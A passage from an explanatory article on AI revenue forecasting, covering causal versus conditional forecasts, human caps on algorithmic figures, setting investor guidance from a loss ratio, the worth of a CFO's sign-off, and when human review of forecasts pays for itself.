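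Even an accurate answer to a conditional question can mislead. Suppose the packaging company usually offers discounts when demand is weak. A system could correctly predict low revenue in quarters with discounts, and a manager might conclude that discounts reduce revenue even if they raise it. To choose a price, the manager needs to know how a discount would affect revenue. At least one company sells forecasts that try to distinguish causation from correlation, but Alexander found no studies of how well they work.

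### Do people predict better when conditions change?

None of these contests measured separately how people and AI perform when conditions change. Chen and colleagues examine the question mathematically. In their model, an algorithm proposes a figure and a person sets an upper limit:

final figure = the lower of the algorithm's figure and the person's limit

If the instrument maker's model forecasts $98 million but a manager knows that the factory can't ship more than $96 million, the final figure is $96 million. Chen and colleagues show that such a limit usually adds nothing if the algorithm keeps improving with more data and the person's knowledge doesn't. The limit can still help when data is plentiful if the algorithm ignores competitors, assumes the wrong mathematical relationship or learns from faulty records.

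A competitor's new product or a change in how customers buy can create the first two problems. A company may also have only a few dozen quarters of revenue, so it lacks the plentiful data that make the algorithm hard to beat. These results suggest that people could plausibly help when the business changes. However, they assume the person's limit is sensible, and they come from theory rather than from tests on finance staff.

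The comparison also depends on the kind of AI. A statistical model that averages eight quarters of closing rates reacts slowly to a new competitor, while an agent that reads the news and the sales team's messages might react the same day. De Neufville once thought that AI's lack of everyday experience was a serious handicap, but now considers it less important because an agent can do a week's research in half an hour. An agent can check historical precedents where a person would have to rely on instinct. De Neufville also notes that agents are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

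People can also forecast badly when conditions change. Alexander reports that this summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Problems this year. AI has since solved one. Both groups have underestimated AI progress every year, so adding a human reviewer wouldn't have corrected the mistake.

No test found so far from 2025 or 2026 compares AI with finance staff at forecasting a company's total revenue. Liao and colleagues tested their agent through a major holiday, a large but predictable change, but did not compare it with human planners. The closest published comparison is still the one from Microsoft, which covers three quarters in 2015 and 2016. A company that believes its analysts are better in unusual quarters can test this by comparing their errors with the system's in quarters with a price change, an acquisition or a new competitor.

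### Choosing what to do with a forecast

An accurate forecast doesn't settle what the company should tell investors. Suppose the packaging company hasn't yet issued guidance for the quarter. Its revenue forecast is normally distributed, with a mean of $194 million and a standard deviation of $6 million. Its executives judge that each dollar of revenue below guidance harms the company three times as much as each dollar above it.

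Let k be that ratio. Raising the guidance by a dollar adds a cost of k if revenue falls short and saves a cost of 1 if revenue comes in higher. The best figure is where the two balance:

k × chance of a shortfall = 1 × chance of an excess

chance of a shortfall = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 3, the chance of a shortfall should be 25%. The best figure is therefore the 25th percentile of the forecast, which is 0.674 standard deviations below the average:

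$194 million − 0.674 × $6 million = about $190 million

Other ratios give other figures:

| Cost of a shortfall compared with an excess | Chance of a shortfall | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | $194.0m |
| 2 times | 33% | $191.4m |
| 3 times | 25% | $190.0m |
| 5 times | 17% | $188.2m |
| 9 times | 10% | $186.3m |

Software can calculate every row, but someone with authority has to choose one. The ratio depends on whose losses count and by how much. A shortfall hurts current shareholders and may reduce executives' bonuses, while guidance that is too low hurts investors who sell because of it. An executive whose bonus depends on beating guidance might prefer a ratio of nine and justify it as prudent.

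A system could estimate the ratio from the company's past guidance and results. If revenue fell below guidance in one quarter out of ten, the company acted as though a shortfall were nine times as bad as a surplus of the same size. But reusing that ratio would also preserve any self-interest that influenced the executives' guidance. The board can use the estimate to question the executives, then approve a ratio before anyone sees the quarter's forecast.

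The choice doesn't have to be exact. If the true ratio is three, guidance of $188.2 million raises the expected cost only about 4% above the minimum, while guidance of $194 million raises it by about a quarter. The company must still describe the $190 million figure honestly, as a level it expects to beat three times in four rather than its best estimate.

Different decisions need different figures from the same forecast. If running out of a part costs twice as much as having one left over, the company should order enough for the 67th percentile, or $196.6 million of sales. An analyst who quietly lowered the forecast to $190 million to suit the guidance would leave the factory short of parts. Finance should therefore approve the $194 million forecast with its range, and let the people responsible for each decision set their own ratio between the cost of too little and the cost of too much.

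De Neufville argues that using forecasts may now be harder than making them. Decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it, and an AI agent can answer far more of those questions than a group of human experts could in the same time. The CFO would then know more about each option but would still have to choose.

### Does a signature help if the signer can't judge the forecast?

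A CFO may sign a forecast without being able to explain how the model produced it. One way to judge the signature's value is to ask how much it changes the chance of an error. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a material error. A competent reviewer approves 95% of sound drafts and 20% of faulty ones:

chance that an approved draft is faulty = (10% × 20%) ÷ (10% × 20% + 90% × 95%) = 2.3%

A signer who can't judge forecasts might approve 95% of sound drafts and 95% of faulty ones. An approved draft would then still have a 10% chance of being faulty, so the approval would tell colleagues nothing about its quality. It could even do harm if they check less carefully because they see the signature.

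Requiring a signature might still improve the system, because a CFO who expects to explain a bad forecast to the board has a reason to pay for independent testing, limit the system's use or refuse to sign. This works only if the signer has the time, money and authority to do those things. An analyst whose manager expects 300 signatures a day can't check each forecast properly. Blaming and dismissing that analyst after an error would not improve the next forecast.

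CFOs sign accounts that include property and pension valuations they couldn't reproduce. They consider who did the work, how others tested it and whether the result fits what they know about the business. Someone signing an AI forecast doesn't need to understand every calculation either, but should at least be able to explain which assumptions matter most, what the forecast leaves out, how far earlier forecasts missed and what news would make them withdraw it.

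That understanding may fade as AI takes over more of the work. Harford compares forecasting to writing an essay, where someone who has an AI write it misses the thinking that comes with drafting. Harford also argues that scenario planning is useful partly because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. Harford has no evidence from finance teams, but the concern is reasonable. An analyst who has never built a forecast may not know that service revenue usually follows equipment sales by six months, and may approve a forecast that has both rising at once. This is another reason for analysts to keep forecasting a few regions by hand.

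### The case for removing review

There is a serious case for ending human review of some forecasts. Reviewers miss errors, their changes help little on average, and executives can use a review to push the number towards a target. If a system forecasts as well as professionals do, a person who steps in may add more error than they remove. For small forecasts, review can also cost more than the errors it prevents. It pays for itself only if:

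share of forecasts with an error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of a review

Suppose a company makes 1,000 customer forecasts a week, and 2% contain an error that costs $400 on average. A reviewer paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes on each forecast and catches 80% of the errors. Each review saves an average of $6.40 and costs $10, so reviewing every forecast loses the company $3,600 a week.

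This argument's main weakness is its assumption that errors happen separately. If an old price list makes all 1,000 forecasts wrong in the same week, the loss could reach $400,000. One such failure every two years would cost an average of about $3,800 a week, slightly more than the company saves by ending review. Checking a sample of 20 forecasts a week would cost $200 and almost certainly reveal a fault that affects them all, so it makes more sense than either full review or none.

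The argument about pressure from executives is harder to answer, because every review gives them an opportunity to interfere. But even without reviewers, executives could press for changes to the system's settings. The rule that every override needs a recorded reason and source addresses the problem more directly, as long as it also covers changes to those settings.

The result is very different for the company-wide forecast. Suppose two reviewers spend a total of ten hours on it at $100 an hour, 5% of drafts contain an error that would cost $500,000 in misplaced hiring, and the reviewers catch half of those errors. The review costs $1,000 and saves an average of $12,500, provided that the reviewers' own changes do no net harm. It would save more than it costs until the error rate fell below one draft in 250. A company that makes only four such forecasts a year could never collect enough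 to show that its system had become that reliable.
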